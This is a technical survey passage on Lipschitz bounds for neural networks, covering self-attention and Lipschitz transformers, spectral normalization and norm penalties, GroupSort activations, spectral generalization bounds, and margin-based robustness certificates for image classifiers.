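This bound is exact for two tokens and for n equal weights, where it gives 1/n. When one token takes all the weight, it gives 0. The softmax is therefore steepest when a token divides its attention between two others, and nearly flat when it attends to one token or to very many equally. On the attention weights of ViT-L, a large image transformer, the bound was on average 3.5% above the true norm, compared with 85% for the earlier bound 2p_1(1 − p_1).

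### Bounds for tokens in a ball

Suppose every token has length at most R. A small change to the tokens affects the outputs in three ways, and we can bound each in Euclidean length over the whole sequence, leaving out the factor ‖W_V‖ until the end:

- The values change. This contributes at most √n, because every token may be attending to the same one, in which case changing that token moves all n outputs equally.
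- The queries change. The effect on output i is the covariance matrix of the tokens, under i's weights, times Aᵀ or A and the change in token i. The covariance matrix has norm at most R², so this contributes at most R²‖A‖.
- The keys change. This contributes at most √n R²‖A‖, since one token's key can affect every output.

The total is ‖W_V‖ (√n + (√n + 1) R²‖A‖). The bound that Yudin and colleagues publish is slightly looser, ‖W_V‖ √n (1 + 2R²‖A‖). It improves on an earlier one by Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*:

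√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

If R, ‖A‖ and ‖W_V‖ all equal 1 and there are 100 tokens, the three bounds are 21, 30 and 38.8. For masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, Castin and colleagues prove the same formula with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1.

The growth with √n is unavoidable at realistic lengths. When W_V is the identity, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant on the ball is at least √(n − 1)/2 for every n up to 1 + e^(2R²γ), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. They measured R²γ at roughly 100 to 1,000 in the language models BERT and GPT-2, so this lower bound applies to any sequence one could process. For n near the top of this range, the constant also grows with R², as the upper bound does. This growth occurs at inputs where one token is at one point and all the others are together at another.

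Another bound, ‖W_V‖ (1 + 3R²‖A‖) e^(2R²‖A‖), does not depend on n. With R²‖A‖ = 1 it is 29.6, which is smaller than the bound from Yudin and colleagues' formula for 98 or more tokens. With R²‖A‖ = 100 it is above 10^89, so it is useless for trained language models.

At most inputs, the slope is much lower than in the worst case. As we scale up a fixed sequence, each token's attention almost always concentrates on a single token, possibly itself, and the slope then approaches a limit of at most ‖W_V‖ √n, a bound that doesn't depend on the radius. The sequence (0, s) is an exception because a token at zero gives all the others equal scores at any scale.

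Castin and colleagues also measured slopes by running power iteration on the Jacobians of attention layers for text extracts of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, the slope grew roughly like n^(1/4). On sequences built to make it steep, it grew like √n. The trained GPT-2 sometimes exceeded √n on real text, apparently because longer extracts also had larger token vectors, so R grew with n.

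### Bounds that use the attention weights

A bound for the whole ball has to allow for the steepest possible attention weights. If we know the weights at a particular input, we can do better. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the tokens and Π the matrix of attention weights, and let p_i be its i-th row. Yudin and colleagues prove that the norm of the Jacobian at X is at most

‖W_V‖ (‖Π‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ max_i ‖M(p_i)‖).

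At the sequence (0, 10), the true norm is 25.5 and this formula gives 101. Their bound for the ball of radius 10 is 284, but it also has to hold for every other pair of tokens in the ball.

In the worst case, the local formula is looser than the ball bounds because ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n. But on 5,000 photographs, with 196 tokens each, it was tighter than the earlier bounds in every head and layer of ViT-L. Using it in a certificate would also require bounding the attention weights at every input in the region. Yudin and colleagues say that a bound near X follows from continuity, but continuity alone does not give the size of the region.

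They also turned the softmax term into a training penalty, which pushes each token's attention towards either a single token or many tokens equally. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a stronger version of the penalty raised accuracy under a standard attack from 13.1% to 18.9% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. A milder version reached 15.5% under attack with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The penalty makes the trained network less steep at the images tested, but attention still has no global Lipschitz constant.

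### Attention with a finite constant

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, so the score is −‖W_Q x_i − W_K x_j‖²/√k, and requires W_Q = W_K. In the sequence (0, 10), with both matrices equal to 1, the first token's score is 0 with itself and −100 with the second token, so the second token gets almost no weight. Distant tokens can affect the output much only if there are very many of them.

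Queries and keys must share one matrix so that every token is at distance zero from itself. With W_Q = 1 and W_K = −1, a token at t has the same score, −4t², with itself and with a token at −3t, and the slope there grows like 12t². *Lipschitz Thinking* writes the distance with two separate matrices and calls the result Lipschitz, but it is not Lipschitz in general.

The bounds for distance-based attention do not depend on the size of the token vectors, but they grow with the number of tokens n, like log n in the ∞-norm and like √n log n in the Euclidean norm. With one-coordinate queries and weights of norm 1, going from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the ∞-norm bound from 11.5 to 18.7 and the Euclidean bound from 115 to 591.

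The drop in accuracy from bounding attention depends on depth. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned to predict the next character of English text at a fixed learning rate. With two layers, the test loss was 1.061 for dot-product attention, 1.168 for distance-based attention, and 1.246 for distance-based attention divided by its ∞-norm bound. The best losses at any depth were much closer: 1.017 with 8 layers, 1.008 with 12, and 1.029 with 16, respectively. The Lipschitz versions made up for weaker layers with greater depth, whereas dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers in this setting.

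Another approach is to normalize the queries and keys, which limits the scores. This alone does not bound the layer, because shifting weight between two values that are far apart still moves the average a long way. LipsFormer, a 2023 design by Qi and colleagues, therefore normalizes the values too. Like layer normalization, this normalization can magnify a change by up to 1/√ε. With ε = 10^−6, 128 tokens, weight norms of 1 and a score multiplier of 12, LipsFormer's bound for a single attention layer is about 4 × 10^8. The official code sets ε to 0, so the layer as implemented may have no finite bound.

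*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* instead builds each attention layer as a gradient descent step, like the residual block with constant 1 described earlier. The step size has to suit the region that contains the tokens. The resulting transformer has constant 1 with respect to one token when the rest of the sequence stays fixed, but its constant with respect to the rest can be larger.

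### Multiplying over a whole transformer

Normalization layers make an ordinary transformer's bound finite, because they confine the tokens that reach each attention layer to a ball. If tokens have 768 coordinates and layer normalization uses unit scales, no shift and ε = 10^−5, every normalized token has length at most √768, about 27.7. For 100 tokens and ‖A‖ = ‖W_V‖ = 1, Yudin and colleagues' bound for one attention head is then 10 × (1 + 2 × 768) = 15,370. Normalization multiplies this by up to 316, so with the skip connection each block has a bound of about 4.9 million. Twelve blocks give about 10^80, without counting the other layers.

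Castin and colleagues suggest absorbing the scale of a simpler normalization layer into the attention weights and then using R = 1. The remaining projection onto the unit sphere has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero, so the product needs a separate factor for it.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed the normalization layers and limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They measure a token's size by its root mean square (RMS), its length divided by the square root of its number of coordinates, and a sequence's size by that of its largest token. The factor √n then disappears, because each output is an average of values.

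Their design makes three other changes:

- Attention divides the dot products by k instead of √k. If all queries, keys and values have RMS size at most 1, attention then has constant 1 with respect to the three together. A further factor of 1/3 allows for all three changing at once.
- Each skip connection computes a weighted average, (1 − α)x + α × block(x), instead of a sum. If the block has constant 1, so does the average. With 24 blocks, α is 1/24.
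- The activation is GELU divided by 1.1289, its largest slope.

If every weight norm is at most 1, the bound does not grow with depth. But dividing by k also restricts attention, because with scores between −1 and 1, no token can receive more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of any other.

For larger tokens, attention's Lipschitz constant is at most max(1, r_v × max(r_q, r_k)), where r_q, r_k and r_v bound the RMS sizes of the queries, keys and values. A program therefore has to bound the tokens' size before it can bound each attention layer's Lipschitz constant.

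The bound grows faster than exponentially with depth because each attention block's factor grows with the square of the token size, and every block can enlarge the tokens. Under the published formulas, with weight norms of up to 16, an attention block can enlarge the tokens by a factor of about 4.5 and the block of dense layers after it can enlarge them by about 10.4, or about 47 for the pair. After j pairs, the next attention block's factor therefore includes 47^(2j). Over 12 pairs, these powers alone multiply to 47^132, which is more than 10^220.

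### Accuracy under small bounds

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. In the table, accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly, and the last column gives the largest activation they observed. Where they tried several ways of limiting the norms, the table shows the most accurate result.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
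|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model saw four times as much text as the baseline. Without any limit on the norms, the redesigned transformer failed to train.

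The bound of 10^264 is probably extremely loose. The same formulas allow activations to reach an RMS size of about 10^20, but the largest activation entry in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. No one has measured how steep the network is, and small activations on ordinary text do not rule out steep regions on other inputs.

The published bounds may also be slightly too low. The formula for the dense blocks divides by 1.1289 even though the rescaled GELU already has Lipschitz constant 1. This lowers the bound by about 6% when the weight norms are 1, and by at most a factor of 4.3 when they are larger. The method that limits the norms is approximate and lets them exceed the limit by around 10%, so a bound computed from the intended limits would be too low.

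Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks. For a model with 768 coordinates per token and 50,257 possible next tokens, as in GPT-2, an RMS bound of 10 allows a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of about 81 for the outputs at one position. The bound is also relative to changes in the vectors that represent the text, and replacing one word with an unrelated one makes a large change, typically about 1.4 times the length of the word's vector.

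Small bounds are easier to reach on easier tasks. A three-layer transformer with 2 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than a published baseline's 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, as of October 2026 no known transformer had certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, and Lipschitz transformers were more useful for stable training than for certification.

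## What happens when the product is penalized or fixed in training?

For an already trained network, the layer-product bound P is often too large to be informative, but a program can reduce P during training. It can penalize the layer norms, divide each matrix by its norm, shrink any matrix whose norm exceeds a limit, or construct matrices that always have norm 1. Since the true Lipschitz constant L is at most P, a small P guarantees a small L, provided the program computes the norms correctly.

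### Why minimize a loose bound?

Some of the excess in P comes from the choice of weights, and training can remove that part. In the alternating network, for example, a penalty on the norms can bring P down to the true Lipschitz constant of 1 without changing the function the network computes.

Other functions need a P above their true constant. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has L = 1, but this network has P = 2, and no other network with one hidden layer has a smaller P. A neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a changes the slope by |aw| at the point where it switches on or off. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, these changes add up to at most P. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero, so P must be at least 2. If training limits P to 1, the steepest multiple of |x| that such a network can represent is |x|/2, whereas limiting L to 1 would allow |x| itself.

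### Penalizing the norms

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add

(λ/2) × (‖W_1‖² + ... + ‖W_m‖²)

to the training loss. To minimize this by gradient descent, a program needs the gradient of a spectral norm. Let u and v be the leading left and right singular vectors of W, so that ‖W‖ = uᵀWv. These vectors already maximize that expression, so small changes in them have no first-order effect. A small change E in the matrix therefore changes the norm by uᵀEv, and the gradient is the matrix uvᵀ. If G is the gradient of the ordinary loss and η is the learning rate, the update is

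W ← W − η(G + λ‖W‖uvᵀ).

For W = diag(2, 1/2) and ηλ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the 2 to 1.8 and leaves the 1/2 unchanged. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, would shrink both entries by 10%. The formula requires the largest singular value to be strictly larger than the second, and Yoshida and Miyato argue that rounding errors prevent exact ties in practice.

These methods estimate each layer's norm with one step of power iteration per update, starting from the vector stored at the previous update. For a dense layer of width n, this takes about 2n² multiplications. Training the layer on a batch of 64 examples takes about 192n², so the step adds about 1% to the layer's training computation.

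Gouk and colleagues point out that this method penalizes a sum, while the Lipschitz bound is a product. The two are closely related in a plain ReLU network. Doubling one layer's weights, halving another's and adjusting the biases can leave the function unchanged, so all the layer norms are equal at a minimum of the penalized loss. The penalty is then (λ/2) × m × P^(2/m), which increases with P, but only slowly in deep networks. With ten layers, halving P from 1,024 to 512 lowers the penalty by 13%.

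### Dividing by the norm

Spectral normalization replaces W with W/‖W‖ whenever the network runs, so each layer has norm exactly 1. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues introduced it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) to stabilize the training of image generators. Such a generator learns from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Spectral normalization limits how fast the discriminator's output can change as its input changes.

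Training still updates the original matrix W. If G is now the gradient with respect to the normalized matrix N = W/‖W‖, the gradient with respect to W is

(G − ⟨G, N⟩uvᵀ)/‖W‖,

where ⟨G, N⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The second term accounts for the effect of W on its own norm. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested whether this term matters. On a subset of Atari games, *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports no loss in performance without it. The method adds nothing to the running time after training, since a program can store the normalized weights.

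Normalization guarantees that P = 1 only if the computed norms are correct. For convolutions, they can be much too small, because Miyato and colleagues, like Yoshida and Miyato, use the norm of the reshaped kernel. As shown earlier, the true norm for a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 1 can be up to three times that value, so ten such layers normalized this way could have a P as large as 3^10 = 59,049.

### Projecting after each step

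Gouk and colleagues let training take an ordinary step, then apply

W ← W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

Here λ is a limit on each layer's norm, not a penalty weight. Matrices within the limit stay as they are, whereas spectral normalization would scale a small matrix up. With m layers, P ≤ λ^m. The same rule works for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, which a program can compute exactly.

The rule gives a closest allowed matrix in operator norm, but other matrices can be equally close. With λ = 1, it turns diag(2, 1/2) into diag(1, 1/4). Lowering only the singular values above the limit would give diag(1, 1/2), which is just as close in spectral norm and leaves the second singular value unchanged, but this requires a singular value decomposition.

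Batch normalization can undo a limit on the weights by scaling the layer's output back up. Gouk and colleagues therefore also project the normalization layer's scaling factors, using the running average of the variance.

### What ReLU networks with small norms cannot compute

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) proves a limit for ReLU networks of any depth in terms of P, the product of the layers' ∞-norms. For a function of one variable, let V be the total amount its slope changes along the line plus the absolute values of its slopes at the two far ends. The input x has V = 2. A weighted sum has a V of at most the largest V among its inputs times the sum of the absolute weights, and a ReLU never increases V, so every such network has V ≤ 2P.

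The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so V = 4 and P must be at least 2. Functions that oscillate need a larger P. On the whole line, sin x has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but infinite V, so no finite P is enough to approximate it arbitrarily well.

This result explains a failure that Gouk and colleagues observed. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 points of sin x + (1/5)cos 19x, for x between −5 and 5. With λ = 1, the networks missed even the slow sine wave. On this interval V is 7.13 for sin x, so in the ∞-norm a close fit needs P of at least 3.57, which with three weight matrices requires λ of at least 1.53. No training method could therefore have succeeded at λ = 1 in that norm, although Gouk and colleagues attributed the failure to the training process because the sine has Lipschitz constant 1. At larger values of λ, the networks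 learned the slow wave and ignored the fast one, as intended.

Huster and colleagues extend their limit to the spectral norm by stating that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ∞-norm. This is false, since the column (1, 1) has spectral norm √2 and ∞-norm 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove a separate theorem for the Euclidean case in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. They consider networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that are increasing, 1-Lipschitz functions of one variable. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

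This is because the gradient passes backwards through the layers, and no layer can lengthen it, so it can end with length 1 only if it keeps its full length at every step. A ReLU that is off sets its coordinate of the gradient to zero, so every neuron that affects the output has to be on, which makes the network linear. Anil and colleagues saw the same tendency in training, where norm-constrained ReLU networks kept most of their activations positive. Keeping activations positive brings the true constant closer to P but leaves the network less able to represent nonlinear functions.

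A penalty on a tighter bound is less restrictive. For the network that computes |x|, the free-gate maximum K is 1, because the network's slope with free gates is d_1 − d_2. Huster and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits and found that penalizing a semidefinite bound on K gave stronger guarantees than penalizing P. Along one line through the input space, the network trained with the semidefinite penalty had V greater than twice its computed bound, so no network with a P as small as that bound could have computed the same function.

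### Sorting activations and orthogonal layers

Anil and colleagues solve this problem with GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin. Sorting only rearranges the values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector.

A two-layer network with MaxMin activation can represent |x| with a norm product of P = 1. Let W_1 be the column (1, −1)/√2 and W_2 the row (1, −1)/√2, both with norm 1. The first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, giving |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the second layer combines them into |x|.

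This matters when a network is used to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference that a 1-Lipschitz function can have between its averages over the two. Suppose one distribution always gives 0 and the other gives −1 or 1 with equal probability. The distance is 1, and |x| attains it. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and P ≤ 1 can reach only 1/2, but the MaxMin network reaches 1. Anil and colleagues also obtained larger, and therefore more accurate, lower bounds with GroupSort than with ReLU on complex high-dimensional distributions.

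"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" proves that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output when the layers' ∞-norms are limited. The paper leaves open whether this also holds when the spectral norms are limited instead.

The weight matrices must preserve length too. Spectral normalization limits only the largest singular value, so the others can still shrink the gradient. Anil and colleagues therefore make all the singular values equal to 1, using a method by Björck and Bowie. In its simplest form, it repeats

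W ← W(3I − WᵀW)/2,

which changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. If every singular value starts between 0 and √3, none is above 1 after the first step. Stopping early therefore keeps the guarantee P ≤ 1, apart from rounding, although the layer may still shrink some vectors.

Each repetition multiplies whole matrices, so for a layer of width 1,000 it takes about 31 times as many multiplications as passing a batch of 64 examples through the layer. Anil and colleagues used two or three repetitions during training and at least 15 at the end.

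Luo and colleagues describe two formulas that give an orthogonal matrix directly. Both start from B = W − Wᵀ, where W is any square matrix. The Cayley transform is

(I + B/2)(I − B/2)^(−1),

and the other formula is the matrix exponential I + B + B²/2 + ... . Luo and colleagues state that the exponential reaches every matrix of the required kind, which is true for complex matrices. With real weights, both formulas give only matrices of determinant 1, so neither can produce a reflection such as diag(1, −1).

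Combining orthogonal layers with MaxMin can make L equal to P. If no layer is wider than the one before it and every matrix has orthonormal rows, the Jacobian also has orthonormal rows at almost every input, so L = P = 1. If a layer is wider than the one before it, L can be smaller than P. For example, the column (1, 1)/√2 followed by MaxMin and the row (1, −1)/√2 gives zero for every input, so L = 0 while P = 1.

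In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) trains networks to predict how a robot's surroundings respond to its actions, using projection and MaxMin to limit how quickly each network's slope changes. The planner repeatedly replaces these networks with linear approximations, which requires a smooth activation, so Younger replaces |a − b| in the formula for MaxMin with √((a − b)² + δ²), where δ = 0.05. For a network with four layers of norm at most 1, Younger's theorem bounds the error of the linear approximation by about 42 times the squared length of the step. The planner converged more often with bounded networks than with unbounded ones.

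### Smooth functions with a fixed bound

The limits above leave open how well a ReLU network can approximate a smooth function if its norms aren't allowed to grow with depth. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, answer this for a modified product, the split spectral norm product (SSNP). When two neurons in a layer have exactly opposite weights and biases, they can't both be on. The SSNP therefore uses, for each layer, the largest norm among the submatrices that include at most one neuron from each such pair.

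The SSNP can be smaller than K. In the identity network, the two neurons in every hidden layer are exact opposites, so each submatrix is a single number with absolute value 1. The SSNP is therefore 1 at any depth, while K and P are 2^k. But training from random weights almost never produces exact opposites, so the SSNP of an ordinary trained network usually equals P.

Shi, Chen and colleagues approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1 using networks of width 3 with D hidden layers and an error of at most 2^(−D). The SSNP of these networks stays below √(2e), about 2.33, at every depth, while the true Lipschitz constant of x² on this interval is 2. In the tent construction described earlier, the slope doubles with each composition. The new construction halves the tent's height so that its slope stays at 1. It scales the signal up between tents and back down later, and these factors cancel in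 the product.

The main theorem covers functions of d variables with smoothness s, which roughly means they have s bounded derivatives. If s is greater than d/2 + 1, networks of depth about D log D can approximate such a function with error of order D^(−s/d), while their width and SSNP stay below fixed limits. Earlier upper bounds on the error under a fixed norm budget did not improve with depth. The theorem does not cover |x|, which is not smooth enough.

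The fixed limit may be extremely large. For functions of one variable with derivatives of size at most 1, the proof bounds the SSNP of one component of the network by 138. For two variables, the bound for the same component exceeds e^(10^12). The construction may need much less than these upper limits, but the limits are no use as numerical Lipschitz bounds.

Shi, Chen and colleagues also prove a result about learning from n noisy observations, where training minimizes the average squared error plus the SSNP times a weight that decreases as n grows. Up to a logarithmic factor, the expected squared error then falls at the best possible rate, n^(−2s/(2s + d)). The expected SSNP stays bounded. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which gradient descent may not do.

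In simulations, they trained networks with 8 neurons per layer and 2 to 10 hidden layers. The table shows some of the results for 500 observations, with squared errors multiplied by 1,000. The slopes are the largest that a grid search found. Function A is a repeated composition, B is a product of cosines and C is a sum of sines.

| Function, inputs and noise level | Error without penalty | Error with penalty | Slope without penalty | Slope with penalty | True slope |
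|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 input, 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 20.75 | 14.27 | 12.56 |
| A, 2 inputs, 0.4 | 41.21 | 34.35 | 25.04 | 7.26 | 8.88 |
| B, 2 inputs, 0.1 | 14.13 | 12.59 | 32.96 | 15.14 | 6.28 |
| C, 1 input, 0.4 | 5.50 | 4.53 | 13.89 | 3.61 | 3.58 |

The penalty usually made the error slightly larger with one input, but with two inputs it reduced the error for functions A and B at every noise level. In the second row, the fitted function is less steep than the true one, so the penalty smoothed away some of the real variation.

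### The product in generalization bounds

A network generalizes well if its error on new data is close to its error on the training data. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, bound the error on new data using P. The margin of an example is the output for its correct class minus the largest output for any other class. For any γ > 0, the probability of a wrong answer is, with high probability, at most the share of training examples with margin γ or less, plus a term of order

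‖X‖ R/(γn),

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term. Here n is the number of training examples, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. The spectral complexity R is P multiplied by

(Σ (r_i/‖W_i‖)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where r_i is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W_i − M_i. The reference matrix M_i, chosen in advance, is typically zero, or the identity for a residual network.

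P appears for much the same reason as in the law of robustness. The proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list, and each later layer can magnify the resulting error by up to its norm. The bound therefore depends on the weights, not only on the function the network computes.

P must be divided by the margin, because multiplying the last layer by 10 makes both ten times larger without changing any answer. In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, the two increases cancel. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound containing the margin but not the norms would not be valid.

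The bound can be useless even when P = 1. With ten orthogonal layers of width 1,000 and zero reference matrices, R is about 31,600. For inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, even ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the main term falls below 1 only with more than a billion training examples.

A bound this large could still help predict which networks generalize better. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. During training, P closely tracked the difference between test and training error, whereas the sum of squared weights did not. P kept growing after that difference levelled off, but dividing P by the margins removed this growth. The margins divided by R also ranked the tasks sensibly, with MNIST easiest, CIFAR-10 harder, and random labels hardest. Weight decay did not visibly improve these margins.

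Those tests used one architecture and mostly compared different datasets. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different training settings and found instead that a measure based on the product of spectral norms correlated negatively with generalization. A lower P is therefore not a reliable sign that a network will do better on new data.

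### Measured effects on accuracy and on the gap

Limiting the norms can nevertheless improve accuracy. Gouk and colleagues compared projection with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on image classifiers. The table shows the classifiers' test accuracy, using the Euclidean norm for projection.

| Network and dataset | Neither | Penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 88.39% | 87.30% | 88.98% |
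| VGG19 with batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 90.45% | not tested | 93.25% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 56.14% | 56.21% | 57.51% |
| VGG19 with batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | 64.17% | not tested | 70.19% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 95.33% | 95.58% | 95.64% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 78.30% | 78.26% | 78.98% |

The penalty did better in Yoshida and Miyato's own experiments. With batches of 4,096 images, it raised a VGG network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.8% to 88.5%, while weight decay raised it to 86.3%. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better than the penalty for both networks they tested on CIFAR-100.

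These gains do not require a small P. Gouk and colleagues chose λ for accuracy, and with 19 layers even λ = 1.5 allows P to reach about 2,200. But when Huster and colleagues penalized P more strongly, accuracy on ordinary digits fell, and eventually the guarantees stopped improving. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were underfitting. Adding layers helped only a little.

There is less evidence about how these methods affect the gap between P and L. Khromov and Singh studied networks without such controls, so the gap they measured for ResNet50 is not evidence about penalized networks. In simulations by Shi, Chen and colleagues, a penalty reduced the slopes themselves, but the comparison does not include the product. The closest measurement is the one by Huang and colleagues described earlier, in which a network trained to keep the global product small had a local bound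 only 2% below that product. But both numbers are upper bounds, so the true constant could be well below them.

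## When does the product certify robustness?

A robustness certificate uses a classifier's lead for its chosen class and a Lipschitz bound to calculate a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. With the layer-product bound P, this distance is usually too small to be useful unless training has kept P small. Distances in this section are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1, unless another norm is named.

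### The margin certificate

A classifier computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. Its margin at an input is the highest score minus the second highest. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that a change to the input cannot alter the chosen class if it is shorter than

margin / (√2 L).

To derive this, let j be the chosen class and i any other class. If the input changes by δ, the score vector changes by some Δ of length at most L‖δ‖. The lead f_j − f_i changes by Δ_j − Δ_i, which is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The margin is the smallest lead over any other class, so the prediction cannot change within the stated distance.

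Using P instead of L gives a shorter distance that is still valid, as long as the program computes the norms correctly and accounts for rounding error. For other p-norms, *Lipschitz Thinking* replaces √2 with 2^(1−1/p), which is 2 for the ∞-norm and 1 for the 1-norm.

A sharper version bounds each difference of two scores separately. Let w_i be the i-th row of the last weight matrix, and let P′ be the product of the norms of all the earlier matrices. The lead f_j − f_i has Lipschitz constant at most

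K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖ P′,

so the certified distance is the smallest value of (f_j − f_i)/K_ji over the other classes i. The class that sets this distance need not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a lead of 1 with K_ji = 1 gives a distance of 1, but a lead of 1.5 with K_ji = 3 gives only 0.5.

The sharper version is never worse than the simple one, because ‖w_j − w_i‖ is at most √2 times the norm of the last matrix. It can be much better. Suppose the last matrix has rows (10, 1) and (10, 0). Its norm is 14.2, so the simple version divides the margin by 20.0 P′. The rows differ by a vector of length 1, so the sharper version divides the margin by P′ and certifies a distance 20 times as long. The large first column changes both scores equally, so it never affects which class wins.

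The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network's answer is both correct and certified at a given distance. *LiST* (2026) explains that the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

### Ordinarily trained networks

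Suppose two networks both have a margin of 2 for some image, but one has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and the other a bound of 10^6. The certified distances are 1.41 and 0.00000141. In an image with 256 levels per colour value, the smallest possible change is one level in one value, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. The second certified distance is about 1/2,800 of that change.

A common benchmark distance is 36/255, about 0.14. Certifying robustness at that distance requires a margin of 0.2 with the first bound and about 200,000 with the second.

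Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, tested the layer product on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The network classified 85.7% of test images correctly, but its layer product was about 10^7, which certified none of them at radius 36/255. A standard attack reduced its accuracy to 31.9%, so even a perfect certificate could have covered at most 31.9% of the images. Tightening the bound is not enough for such a network, because small perturbations can change most of its answers.

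*Lipschitz Thinking* gives a similar example with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but it disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant at most 1 certifies a distance of 0.24 for the same image with a margin of only 0.34.

In a smaller network, the main problem was that the bound was loose. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that P was about 40 times the global constant of an ordinarily trained convolutional network, while the global constant was only 1.13 times the local one. The median certified distance was 0.012, while the median change an attack needed was 0.97. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they found, so the factor of 40 may be too high.

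### Training with the certificate in the loss

For a target distance c, Lipschitz-margin training adds √2 c L to the score of every class except the correct one before computing the loss, where L is the current layer-product bound. The loss is then small only if the correct class leads by more than √2 c L, which is the condition for certifying distance c.

For example, suppose the correct class scores 3 and its rival scores 1, with c = 1. If the bound is 1, the rival's adjusted score is 2.41 and the correct class still leads. If the bound is 2, the adjusted score is 3.83, which exceeds 3, so the loss treats the image as misclassified. Gradient descent can correct this by widening the margin or reducing the layer norms. The extra computation is about what one more image in each training batch would require.

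On the small network, this training raised the median certified distance from 0.012 to 1.02. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white has length 1, so for more than half the test images no change to a single pixel can alter the answer. P also became much tighter, at an estimated 1.42 times the global constant. The certificate is weaker in the ∞-norm. A distance of 1.02 covers a change of only 0.036 to every pixel, whereas a slower method by Kolter and Wong certified changes of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples on the same network.

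The target c has to be chosen with care because, if it is extremely large, the best network is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless.

GloRo networks, which Leino and colleagues introduced, build the certificate into the classifier itself. They add an artificial class, ⊥, that stands for "not certified". If j is the chosen class and ε is the target distance, the score of ⊥ is the largest value of

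f_i + ε K_ji

over the other classes i. This is the highest score any rival could reach, relative to class j, after a change of length ε. If f_j is still higher, the answer is certified. Otherwise ⊥ wins, and the network declines to give a certified answer.

Training treats ⊥ as an extra class that is never the correct label, so an ordinary classification loss penalizes both wrong and uncertified answers. Unlike Lipschitz-margin training, the method does not change the scores of competing classes, so it does not penalize a class whose score is already far below the top one.

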